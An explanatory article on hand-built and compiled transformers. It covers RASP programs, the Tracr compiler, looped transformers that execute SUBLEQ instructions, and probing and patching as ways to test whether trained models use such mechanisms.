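# Hand-built and looped transformers that execute programs

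## What hand-built transformers are and what they are meant to prove

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers in its matrices. These normally come from training, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good. A hand-built transformer has the same architecture, but its weights come from a person, a proof or a compiler. Someone chooses an algorithm, then works out the weights that make the network run it. Researchers also call such a network a construction.

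In *The Transformer Cookbook*, Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) collect techniques for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's parameters. They hope to learn from such networks which problems transformers can solve, which mechanisms they might use and where their limits lie. Which problems transformers can solve is a mathematical question, but which mechanisms they might use is partly a question about trained models, and a construction alone cannot answer it.

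### The parts of a transformer

The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. An input layer turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, called its embedding, by adding one vector that depends on the token to another that depends on its position in the sequence. Each position keeps one vector, and every layer reads it and adds to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far, so what one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it.

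The residual stream therefore works as memory. A builder might use one coordinate for a running total and another for a yes/no flag. Training does not label coordinates this way. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. In a trained model, a variable may lie along any direction, or along none that a person would pick out.

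Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. Write $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$. A single attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each position with three weight matrices:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

It then scores every pair of positions, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and adds up the values in those proportions:

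$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad y_i = W_O \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d_{\text{key}}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The queries and keys determine where information comes from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information is moved and which coordinates it arrives in. The layer runs several heads in parallel and adds all their outputs to the residual stream.

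A model that generates text also has a causal mask, which lets position $i$ draw only on itself and earlier positions. The mask does this by setting $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever $j > i$. Transformers without the mask, called encoders, let every position draw on every other. Many hand-built constructions are encoders, although today's language models are not.

The second part of a layer is the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. It treats each position separately, with the same weights everywhere:

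$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2, \qquad \text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

This is enough to build something. Take a very small program: start with 7, and subtract 3 until the result is zero or less. The values run 7, 4, 1, −2. Let one coordinate of the residual stream hold the current whole number $x$, set the attention weights to zero, and choose an MLP with two hidden units so that the layer computes

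$$x \;\leftarrow\; x - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x) + 3\,\text{ReLU}(x-1)$$

When $x$ is a whole number above zero, the two ReLU terms differ by one and the layer subtracts 3. When $x$ is zero or negative, both terms are zero and $x$ doesn't change. So the layer performs one round of the program while $x$ is positive and keeps the answer unchanged once the program has finished. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) use the same pair of units in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* to test whether an integer is zero or less.

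Hand-built transformers often use a different kind of attention from real models. Softmax attention gives every unmasked position some weight, even if its score is low. Many proofs instead use hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position or positions. Suppose three positions score 2, 2 and 0. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Average-hard attention splits the weight evenly between the top two (0.5, 0.5, 0), and unique-hard attention gives it all to one of them (1, 0, 0). Hard attention is useful for hand-building because it can fetch one item exactly, as a computer fetches the content of a memory cell. But only softmax attention is in wide use, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

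The gap can often be bridged. If the builder multiplies the scores by ten, softmax gives the third position a weight of roughly one billionth, and a tiny bias that depends on position can break the tie between the first two. This requires large model weights, which have to grow with the input length because the small attention weights on the wrong positions add up. In the lookup that Giannou and colleagues build, the multiplier must be at least $\log(n^3/\epsilon)$ for an input of length $n$ and an error of $\epsilon$. Yang and colleagues don't list every construction for every kind of attention. They list one for fetching the content of the previous position under the two kinds of hard attention but not under softmax, and one for averaging over all positions under softmax and average-hard attention but not under unique-hard, so a theorem about one kind of attention needs to be checked before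 it is applied to another.

Most constructions also leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that real transformers apply to their vectors. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that this step can drastically change what a transformer can compute, depending on how it is modelled.

### A fixed number of steps, and two ways to get more

A transformer processes all positions within a layer at the same time, but it runs its layers one after another. A transformer with twelve layers therefore performs twelve rounds of attention and MLP, whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) describe this as iteration along the transformer's depth rather than along the length of its input.

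This is a hard limit on the obvious way to run the subtraction program, which uses one layer per subtraction. Three copies of the layer above take 7 to −2. Starting from 70, the program needs 24 subtractions, so three layers would only get it to 61. More positions would not help, because each subtraction needs the result of the one before. Complexity theorists make the same point more generally by comparing a fixed stack of layers to a constant-depth circuit, in which the longest path from input to output does not grow with the size of the input.

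One remedy is to loop the layers. A looped transformer feeds the output of its whole stack back in as input and repeats this as often as the task requires. With a loop, the single subtraction layer can start from 70 or 7,000 using the same weights and a different number of passes.

The other remedy is chain of thought. The model produces a token, appends it to the input, and runs again on the longer sequence, so it can read what it wrote earlier. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares this with looping. If $T$ is one run of the transformer, looping replaces the current vectors $f$ with $T(f)$, whereas chain of thought keeps the text $f$ and appends the new token $T(f)$. Each pass of a loop recomputes every position and carries full vectors forward, while each step of chain of thought adds one discrete token.

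This difference affects speed. Xu and Sato represent a computation as a graph, with an arrow from each intermediate result to the results that depend on it. They show that a sufficiently wide looped transformer needs a number of passes proportional to the graph's depth, while chain of thought can do the computation in a number of tokens proportional to the graph's size. Adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions but only three rounds, so the looped transformer needs fewer steps. It loses this advantage in repeated subtraction, because each subtraction needs the result of the one before.

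### Three things that people build

The simplest construction puts one program in the weights. In the subtraction layer, for example, the matrices contain both the number 3 and the stopping rule, so subtracting 4 instead requires computing new matrices. Weiss and colleagues designed a programming language, RASP, for writing such programs. It has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer cannot repeat its layers as many times as the input requires.

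A programmer who had to fit the subtraction program into a fixed depth would probably not subtract at all. For a positive starting number, the final value depends only on the remainder after division by 3: remainder 0 ends at 0, remainder 1 at −2, and remainder 2 at −1. A network that finds the remainder and looks up the answer computes the same function as the program, but it doesn't run the program, because it never passes through the intermediate values 4 and 1.

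The weights of an interpreter run in a loop contain no particular program, only the procedure for carrying out whatever instructions are in its input. The instructions for the example might read: (1) subtract 3 from $x$, and stop if the result is zero or less; (2) go back to line 1. The input sequence holds these two lines, the numbers 7 and 3, and a counter that marks the current line. On each pass, the network looks up the current line, fetches the numbers it refers to, subtracts if instructed, writes the result over the old value and moves the counter. After five passes (lines 1, 2, 1, 2, 1), the memory holds −2. Starting from 10 and subtracting 4 would require changing only the input, not the weights. Giannou and colleagues compare the input to a punchcard, and their nine-layer machine uses a single type of instruction, SUBLEQ, which subtracts one number from another and jumps if the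 result is zero or less. This generality requires more sequential computation, since five passes through nine layers add up to 45 layers, while a purpose-built network can do the same calculation in three.

An interpreter that writes a trace also takes the program as input, but it keeps its records as text. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026), each step appends the memory addresses it has changed, their new values and the updated program counter. For the example, the record would run roughly: $x$ is 4, go to line 2; go to line 1; $x$ is 1, go to line 2; go to line 1; $x$ is −2, stop. Because nothing is overwritten, the 4 is still in the text when the program reaches −2, and the attention heads have to find the latest entry for $x$. Language models generate text in the same way, by appending to it, and a person can check the record line by line,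 which isn't possible with the looped machine's internal vectors.

### What an existence proof claims

The theorems behind these machines state that a transformer with a particular ability exists. Giannou and colleagues, for example, state informally that there is a looped transformer with at most thirteen layers that can emulate a general-purpose computer, and they prove it by giving the weight matrices. Such a proof is conclusive about what the architecture can do, such as carry out conditional jumps.

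The SUBLEQ machine handles integers of a fixed number of bits, and its vectors grow with that number and with the logarithm of the input length. Yang and colleagues ask builders to state how their weights depend on the maximum input length and how hard those weights are to compute. They note that without some restriction, a builder could store the answers in the weights and "solve" problems that no computer can solve.

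An existence proof does not show that training would find such weights or that the models now in use contain them, though people often take it to support both claims. Whoever writes the proof can choose one setting from the vast set of possible weights by whatever means are convenient, such as multiplying scores until softmax is nearly hard, giving each variable a separate coordinate, or coding positions in binary. Training starts from random weights and makes small corrections to improve predictions, and the proof does not show where that process ends up. It may miss the constructed solution entirely, or settle on something like the remainder rule, which gets the same answers by other means. Even if an experiment shows that a small network can learn the construction when trained on that one task, a language model trained on general text may still have learned something else.

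The builders mostly know that their constructions may not describe trained models. Giannou and colleagues suggest that models such as GPT-3 could conceivably use similar internal subroutines, but caution that their way of designing constructions "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained". Weiss and colleagues report that a transformer trained on a task only occasionally arrives at the RASP solution. Kolaitis and Sengupta, who survey the theorems three years after the looped machine, still see relating those theorems to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge.

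A construction does give researchers a specific hypothesis, though. If a trained network repeatedly subtracts 3, the values 4 and 1 should appear somewhere between input and output, and the later layers should depend on them.

### Probing and patching

A linear probe tests whether a value is present. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, saves the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, and fits a linear formula that predicts the value from the saved vector. If the formula also works on inputs not used in the fitting, the vector carries the information.

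A probe can find a value in a network's activations even if the network does not use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat probes as a way to find hypotheses, not as a test of cause. In the subtraction program, for example, the running value after one subtraction is the starting number minus 3. A probe for that value will succeed in any network that still carries the starting number in linear form, including one that answers by remainders and never subtracts. Barez, Wu and colleagues also note that a failed probe does not show that the information is absent.

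Activation patching tests whether the network uses the running value that the probe found. The researcher runs the network on 7 and on 8, for which the correct answers are −2 and −1 and the running values after the first subtraction should be 4 and 5. In the first run, she replaces the part of the residual stream where the probe found the running value with the same part from the second run, then lets the remaining layers finish. If those layers subtract from the copied value, the output changes from −2 to −1. If the network has already computed the answer and stored it elsewhere, the output stays at −2. She replaces only part of the vector because, with a single position at work, replacing all of it would replay the second run, and the output would change under either hypothesis.

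To test whether a set of components is necessary for a behaviour, researchers overwrite those components in the same way and check whether the behaviour suffers. To test whether the set is sufficient, they overwrite everything else and check whether the behaviour survives. The results are seldom clear-cut in trained networks. Barez and colleagues report that the mechanisms researchers isolate typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. Trained models also tend to have redundant pathways, so a patch may change nothing only because the network had a second copy of the number.

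## Writing a program in RASP and compiling it into weights

Every operation in RASP corresponds to something a transformer layer does. A programmer can write string reversal in three lines of RASP and work out from them how many layers and attention heads a transformer needs to do it. Weiss and colleagues, who designed the language, provided software that draws the flow of information through the layers but doesn't produce weights. A compiler that does came two years later.

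### The operations

A RASP program works on sequences the same length as the input and on square tables that relate every position to every other. It starts with two sequences, `tokens`, which holds the input symbols, and `indices`, which holds their positions counted from zero. For the input "abc", these are a, b, c and 0, 1, 2. They correspond to the transformer's input embeddings.

Element-wise operations change each entry separately. For "abc", `indices + 1` is 1, 2, 3 and `tokens == "a"` is true, false, false. In a transformer, the MLP computes these operations. RASP allows any element-wise function because a large enough MLP can approximate practically any function, so a program does not specify how large the MLPs must be.

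Moving information between positions takes two operations. The first, `select`, takes a sequence of keys $k$, a sequence of queries $q$ and a condition $p$, and builds a selection matrix:

$$S_{ij} = p(k_j, q_i)$$

Row $i$ marks the positions that position $i$ will draw on. The second, `aggregate`, averages a sequence of values $v$ over the marked positions:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{j \in S_i} v_j$$

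Here $S_i$ is the set of positions marked in row $i$. If no positions are marked, the result is a default value, usually 0. Together the two operations make up one attention head. The selection matrix is the attention pattern, with equal weight on every marked position, as in average-hard attention. The condition can compare only one key with one query at a time, because a real head computes each score from two positions.

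The last operation, `selector_width`, counts the marked positions in each row. Weiss and colleagues build it from the other operations, using a trick that also appears in most hand-built transformers that do counting.

### Reversing "abc" and counting the letters of "hello"

The program for reversal is short:

```
opp_index = length - indices - 1
flip      = select(indices, opp_index, ==)
reverse   = aggregate(flip, tokens)
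```

For "abc" the length is 3, so `opp_index` is 2, 1, 0. The first position therefore selects the position whose index is 2, the second selects index 1 and the third selects index 0:

$$\text{flip} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Aggregating the tokens with this matrix gives c, b, a. Each row selects only one position, so that position's letter passes through unchanged instead of being averaged with others, which would be meaningless for letters.

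The program uses `length`, which a transformer doesn't receive as input and has to compute. One head attends equally to all positions and averages a sequence that is 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else. For "abc", every position receives 1/3, and the MLP turns 1/3 into 3.

A histogram, in RASP, gives each letter the number of times it occurs in the input. The selector is `select(tokens, tokens, ==)`, which for "hello" produces

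$$\begin{array}{c|ccccc} & h & e & l & l & o \\ \hline h & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ e & 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ l & 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ l & 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ o & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{array}$$

The row totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, which is the answer. But a head cannot add up a row, because it averages. If every position had the value 1, the average over the matches would be 1 whether there was one match or twenty.

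The way round this is to put a start token in front of the input and have every position attend to it as well as to its matches. The start token carries the value 1 and all other positions carry 0. With $k$ matches the head returns

$$x = \frac{1 \cdot 1 + k \cdot 0}{1 + k} = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

and the MLP recovers the count as $1/x - 1$. In "hello", each l attends to the start token and to both l's, receives 1/3, and ends up with 2. The h attends to the start token and itself, receives 1/2, and ends up with 1.

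Without a start token, position 0 has to serve as one, which makes the count 1 too low for any letter that matches the one at position 0. A second head detects whether position 0 was a match, and the MLP adds 1 if it was. For the h in "hello", the first head gives a count of 0 and the correction brings it to 1.

The trick is exact in RASP but gets harder in practice as the counts grow. The MLP receives 0.5 and 0.333 for counts of 1 and 2, but 0.0100 and 0.0099 for counts of 99 and 100. It must therefore separate values that are closer together, and the stray attention on wrong positions has to stay smaller than the gap between them.

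Other researchers had noticed that some heads in BERT, an early trained transformer encoder, put much of their attention on separator tokens, and interpreted this as a way for the heads to do nothing. Weiss and colleagues suggest that these tokens might instead serve as the neutral position that counting needs, but they did not test this on BERT.

### Reading off the number of layers and heads

Each `aggregate` becomes one attention head, and the head must sit in a later layer than anything it depends on. Element-wise operations go into the MLP of the earliest layer where their inputs are ready. Two aggregations that use the same selector in the same layer can share a head.

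Reversal needs two layers with one head each. The first layer's head computes $1/n$, where $n$ is the length, and its MLP uses that to compute the opposite index. The second layer's head needs this index to form its queries and fetch the right letters. The histogram needs one layer, with one head if there is a start token and two if there isn't.

A "double histogram" shows how one program can build on another. For each token, it gives the number of distinct tokens that occur equally often, so "abbc" gives 2, 1, 1, 2, since a and c each occur once and b is the only letter that occurs twice. The program takes two layers and three heads. In the first layer, one head counts each letter and another marks each letter's first appearance. The head in the second layer then counts the first appearances of letters that occur as often as the current one.

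Harder tasks can also fit in a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether brackets of several types, such as round and curly ones, balance and nest correctly. To match each closing bracket with its opening one, the program gives every bracket a depth, which for "(())()" is 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1. It then numbers the brackets within each depth, which gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4. A closing bracket's partner is the bracket at the same depth with the preceding number. The program compiles to four layers with at most two heads each, and supporting more bracket types lengthens a list in the code without adding layers.

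These figures are upper bounds, because a better program or a trained transformer may use fewer layers. They also leave out the width of the residual stream, which RASP does not specify.

### Training transformers of the predicted size

Weiss and colleagues tested the bounds by training ordinary transformers on input–output pairs alone. For each task, they used 50,000 sequences of up to 100 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions, with four training runs per model size. Besides the tasks above, they included sorting, listing the tokens by frequency, and labelling every prefix of a bracket sequence as balanced, still completable or broken.

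They then trained smaller networks, with one fewer head per layer or one fewer layer. In the last variant, they removed a layer but doubled the number of heads and the width of the residual stream, to check that any drop in accuracy came from having fewer layers rather than fewer heads. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Predicted layers, heads per layer | Predicted size | One head fewer | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads |
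|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 2, 1 | 99.9 | – | 23.1 | 41.2 |
| Histogram, no start token | 1, 2 | 99.9 | 91.9 | – | – |
| Double histogram | 2, 2 | 99.0 | 73.5 | 40.5 | 83.5 |
| Sorting | 2, 1 | 99.8 | – | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Tokens by frequency | 3, 2 | 93.9 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 90.2 |
| Brackets, one type | 2, 1 | 99.3 | – | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| Brackets, two types | 3, 1 | 99.7 | – | 98.8 | 94.1 |

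The predicted sizes were sufficient for nearly every task, but it is less clear whether they were necessary. (The figure of three layers for two bracket types assumes an extra operation that picks the best match, which plain RASP doesn't have.) With one layer fewer, reversal fails and accuracy on the double histogram drops sharply, although doubling the number of heads recovers much of that drop. The bracket tasks lose only a few points. Sorting loses almost nothing, and the single-layer networks seem to use a shorter method. With only 100 possible symbols, one head that attends evenly to the whole input can give every position the frequency of each symbol, and each position can then compute locally which symbol belongs there. The RASP program instead compares tokens pair by pair and would work with an alphabet of any size.

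A single layer can apparently manage reversal too, under easier conditions. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained one-layer sequence-to-sequence models, which write their output one symbol at a time, to reverse strings of a's and b's. Accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect within the range of lengths used in training, for example 31 to 40 symbols, but the models failed as soon as strings were longer or shorter than that. These results aren't directly comparable with the 23.1 per cent in the table, because both the architecture and the alphabet differ. Still, the models had evidently learned something narrower than the RASP program, which measures the length of each input and so would have reversed the shorter strings as well.

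High accuracy at the predicted size is also weak evidence that a network runs the program, so Weiss and colleagues compared the trained networks' attention patterns with those of the programs. Of eight tasks (counting the histogram with and without a start token as two), only the histogram with a start token produced a trained head that matched the program. Reversal matched in part. The second-layer head selected the opposite position, as `flip` does, but the first-layer head leaned towards the last position, whereas the program spreads attention evenly. Attending to the last position would also give the length, since the last index is always one less than the length. For the other six tasks, the patterns did not match.

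A further experiment added a training penalty for any difference between the network's attention and the program's. It used one network each for the double histogram, sorting and tokens by frequency, and all three reached at least 99 per cent accuracy with attention maps that resemble the compiled ones. So ordinary weights can carry out these programs, and gradient descent can find such weights when the training signal includes the attention patterns. Without the penalty, the networks mostly learned different attention patterns.

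This is less surprising given how many programs can solve a single task. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hard-coded six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. All six have the same input-output behavior, but four sort the list and compare it with the numbers 1 to 10, while the other two look for duplicates, since ten numbers drawn from 1 to 10 must be a permutation if none repeats.

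### Tracr, a compiler from RASP to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supplied the missing step. Tracr is a compiler that takes a RASP program written in Python and produces the weight matrices of a transformer. Their main example computes, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
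frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input x, a, c, x the answer is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiler first turns the program into a graph, with a node for each operation and arrows from inputs to results. `is_x` depends on `tokens`, and `frac_prevs` depends on both `is_x` and `indices`. The compiler then works out every value each node could take, which is possible because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length in advance. For example, with at most three tokens, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. The compiled network therefore has a maximum input length, although the RASP program doesn't.

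**Encodings.** Each variable is either categorical or numerical. A categorical variable gets one coordinate for each possible value, with a 1 in the coordinate of the current value and 0 in the rest (a "one-hot" vector). A numerical variable gets a single coordinate that holds its value. Tokens and indices are categorical, while `is_x` and `frac_prevs` are numerical.

The compiler translates each element-wise operation into an MLP. For categorical variables, the MLP is a lookup table. For numerical ones, its first layer sorts the input into small intervals and its second layer assigns an output to each interval.

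The compiler turns each selector into an attention matrix $W$. If $q$ is the one-hot vector for index $a$ and $k$ is the one-hot vector for index $b$, then $q^\top W k$ is the entry of $W$ in row $a$ and column $b$. The compiler can therefore write any condition on $a$ and $b$ directly into the matrix. For `prevs`, it puts a 1 wherever $b \le a$ and a 0 elsewhere. It then multiplies the matrix by 100 so that softmax behaves almost like hard attention.

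Tracr requires a start token, which scores 50 in an ordinary selector. In the example, the token "a" at index 1 gives a score of 100 to the first x and to itself, 50 to the start token and 0 to the rest. Softmax assigns 0.5 each to the x and the "a", and about $10^{-22}$ to the start token. `is_x` is 1 at the x and 0 at the "a", so the head returns 1/2. If a position selects nothing, the start token has the highest score, so it receives almost all the attention and supplies the default value of 0. To count matches, the compiler raises the start token's score to 100, the same as the matches, and the head returns $1/(1+k)$ as before.

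The compiler assigns each block to a layer according to the longest chain of operations that leads to it, then uses some rules of thumb to combine blocks that can run in parallel. The result is correct but not always as small as possible. Because a transformer layer starts with attention and this program starts with an element-wise step, the compiled model has an idle attention layer, an MLP that computes `is_x`, an attention layer that computes `frac_prevs`, and an idle MLP. A person could omit `is_x`, because the token encoding already has a coordinate that is 1 at every x, and the head could average that coordinate directly.

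To assemble the weights, the compiler gives each variable its own coordinates in the residual stream and reserves them in every layer, even those that don't use the variable. It merges blocks that share a layer, splits each attention matrix into separate query and key matrices, and pads everything to the same size. The example's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including the constant 1 that the MLPs use as a bias, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

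Tracr cannot compile everything RASP allows. In RASP a programmer may combine two selectors with "or", but attention scores don't combine that way. If each condition adds 100 to the score, positions that meet both conditions score 200 and positions that meet only one score 100. Softmax then puts all its weight on the first group, although "or" should treat both groups equally. Lindner and colleagues prove that, when the two selectors use unrelated variables, no other choice of scores solves this except in special cases. An earlier MLP can merge the variables into pairs, but that takes one coordinate for every combination, so 100 tokens and 100 positions would need 10,000 coordinates. For sorting with duplicates, the original RASP program breaks ties with a combined selector, while Lindner and colleagues add a small multiple of the position to each key. They still compiled a program for every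 task in the original RASP paper, after rewriting a few of the programs.

The networks Tracr compiles have no causal mask by default. Tracr can add one, but then some programs stop working. For example, the computation of `length` fails because the first position can no longer attend to the rest of the input.

### Compressing a compiled model

A compiled residual stream is wide and mostly zeros. Reversing sequences of up to 100 tokens, drawn from 100 symbols, would need at least 400 coordinates under Tracr's scheme, with 100 each for the token, its index, the opposite index and the output. The networks that Weiss and colleagues trained on this task had 256 coordinates. Trained networks are thought to save space through superposition, storing more variables than dimensions by letting the variables' directions overlap.

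Lindner and colleagues tried to produce this in compiled models. They froze all the compiled weights and trained a single $D \times d$ matrix $W$, which compresses the original $D$ dimensions into a smaller number $d$. Every layer writes to the smaller stream through $W$ and reads from it through $W^\top$. The training objective gave equal weight to producing correct outputs and to matching each layer's output to that of the same layer in the original model.

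Lindner and colleagues compressed the "fraction of x" model from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of accuracy. At 8 dimensions, the coordinates for the token x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly had their own directions. The coordinates for the tokens a, b and c, which the task never uses, had disappeared. The position coordinates overlapped, which does little harm because only one of them is active at a time. Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions with the most variation, did not single out the variables the task needs.

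The compressed model for sorting was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way. The difference came from how the two models stored each token's target position. The original stored it as a one-hot vector, while the compressed model seems to have stored it as a number along a single direction.

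Training could change only one matrix, and the objective penalised departures from the original layers, but the model still learned a different representation that gave the same answers. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the model exactly, which matters to anyone who wants a realistic network with a known mechanism.

Uncompressed Tracr models differ from trained transformers in more than width. They have no layer normalisation. Each variable lies along labelled coordinates, so a person can read the computation from the activations. Each attention head either selects a position or ignores it. The models output a definite answer, whereas a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Lindner and colleagues expect that a better compiler would remove some of these differences. They also point out that rotating the residual stream would hide the labelled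 coordinates.

### Other languages for building transformers

Researchers mostly use the RASP dialects RASP-L, C-RASP and D-RASP, and the related language ALTA, to study what transformers learn. Two other related languages were designed for tasks that are awkward to write in RASP.

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) wanted a transformer that generates text by following an example in its prompt. The prompt might pair "the program was translated by a compiler" with "translated (a compiler, the program)" and then give "my big dog was chased by a small black cat". The correct continuation is "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". Their programming language, PSL, is based on the production systems of classical AI, in which a program is a list of rules, each with a condition and an action. Each rule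 becomes one layer of the transformer.

Suppose the network has generated "chased (a small". One rule's condition is met by a position in the new sentence that continues the same phrase and whose preceding word matches the word just generated. The position of "black" meets this condition, and the rule's action copies "black" to the output. In the compiled transformer, queries and keys test the condition and the value vector carries out the action. Researchers had already found attention heads that copy this way, called induction heads, in trained language models. The full program has 24 rules for labelling the parts of the prompt and 7 for writing the continuation.

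PSL conditions can only test whether variables have equal or specified values, whereas a RASP selector may use any condition on a key and a query. The compiled PSL network uses a discrete form of attention that ordinary transformers lack, and it needs no MLPs because it only copies symbols. Unlike RASP, PSL allows a block of rules to repeat until some condition holds, and Smolensky and colleagues use this to prove that PSL can express any computable function. They present the work as a result about what such networks can compute, and leave open whether training produces anything similar.

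*Transformers are Efficient Compilers, Provably* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses Cybertron, a language for writing proofs, to show that a transformer encoder with hard attention can do three of a compiler's jobs for a small C-like language: build the syntax tree, work out which declaration each name refers to, and find type errors. Spelling out such a construction matrix by matrix would be unmanageable, and RASP has only simple types. Cybertron's richer type system lets a proof handle tree nodes, symbols and error messages directly, and much of the argument consists of reasoning about code that passes the type checker.

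Zhai and colleagues prove that if the nesting of the code and the chains of type inference stay within a fixed depth, the transformer's number of parameters needs to grow only with the logarithm of the code's length. They also prove that a recurrent network, which reads the code token by token into a fixed-size memory, can find the type errors only if its number of parameters grows at least in proportion to the length.

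## Building a looped transformer that runs machine instructions

Unlike a compiled RASP model, the looped transformer of Giannou and colleagues reads its program from the input and carries out one instruction per pass. Each instruction has the form SUBLEQ $a, b, c$, whose three parts are addresses:

$$\text{mem}[b] \leftarrow \text{mem}[b] - \text{mem}[a]; \quad \text{if } \text{mem}[b] \le 0 \text{ go to } c, \text{ otherwise go to the next line}$$

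One instruction is enough because programmers can build the others from it. To add $x$ to $y$, a program subtracts $x$ from a cell $z$ that holds zero, leaving $-x$ in $z$, and then subtracts $z$ from $y$. To jump unconditionally, it subtracts $z$ from itself, which always gives zero and so triggers the jump.

### Scratchpad, memory and commands

The program that keeps subtracting 3 from 7 takes three lines:

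```
0: SUBLEQ a, b, 2
1: SUBLEQ z, z, 0
2: halt
```

The memory starts with a = 3, b = 7 and z = 0. Line 0 subtracts a from b and jumps to line 2 once b is zero or less. Line 1 always jumps back to line 0.

The transformer's input is a matrix with one column per position, divided into three groups. The scratchpad holds the data in use and the program counter, which is the address of the current line. Each memory column holds a number, and each command column holds a line of the program. This program fits into eight columns:

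| Column | Contents | Before the first pass | After the first pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | scratchpad, with program counter | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | z | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | constant for halting | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | a | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | b | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | line 0 | (3, 4, 7) | (3, 4, 7) |
| 6 | line 1 | (1, 1, 5) | (1, 1, 5) |
| 7 | line 2 | (1, 2, 7) | (1, 2, 7) |

A command is a list of three column numbers. Line 0 becomes (3, 4, 7) because a is in column 3, b is in column 4 and line 2 is in column 7. The halt command is an ordinary SUBLEQ that subtracts 0 from −1 and jumps to itself because the result is negative. The first two memory cells must therefore hold 0 and −1. Here z can also serve as the 0 because the program never changes it.

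Addresses are in binary, with −1 in place of 0. Column 5 is 101 in binary, so its address is the vector $(+1, -1, +1)$. An input with $n$ columns needs addresses of $\log_2 n$ bits, which is three here. The machine stores numbers the same way, with $N$ bits each, and represents negative numbers in two's complement, the usual convention in computers. With four bits, 7 is 0111 and −2 is 1110.

Each column is a vector of $8\log_2 n + 3N + 1$ coordinates, or 37 in this example. They provide room for a command, a stored number, two operands, a copy of the current command, the program counter, the column's own address and a bit that marks the scratchpad. Most coordinates are zero in most columns. With a million columns and 32-bit numbers, each column would need only about 257 coordinates.

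### Reading and writing by attention

To read from an address, the scratchpad uses that address as its query, and every other column uses its own address as its key. Matching addresses score $\log_2 n$, and each bit that differs lowers the score by 2. When the program counter is 5, column 5 scores 3. Columns 1, 4 and 7 each differ by one bit and score 1, and the other memory and command columns score lower.

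The scratchpad also scores 3 against itself, because Giannou and colleagues use the same matrix for queries and keys. Hard attention therefore splits its weight evenly between the scratchpad and column 5, and the head returns the average of the scratchpad's old content and the content it is meant to fetch. The MLP then doubles the average and subtracts the old content:

$$2 \cdot \frac{v_{\text{old}} + v_{\text{new}}}{2} - v_{\text{old}} = v_{\text{new}}$$

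The bit that marks the scratchpad switches this correction off in all other columns.

This averaging means that writing needs almost no extra design. Column 5 and the scratchpad attend to each other, so both receive the same average. To write instead of read, the builder keeps the same attention weights and has the MLP apply the correction in the memory columns. Columns whose address doesn't match attend only to themselves and keep their content.

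### One instruction in nine layers

The table follows the first pass, in which the machine executes line 0.

| Step | What happens in the first pass | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the command | the scratchpad copies (3, 4, 7) from column 5 | 1 |
| Fetch the operands | two heads copy 3 and 7 from columns 3 and 4 | 1 |
| Subtract | 7 − 3 = 4 | 3 |
| Write back | column 4 changes from 7 to 4 | 1 |
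| Test the sign | 4 is positive, so the flag is 0 | 1 |
| Update the counter | the counter moves from 5 to 6 | 2 |
| Round | small errors disappear | 1 |

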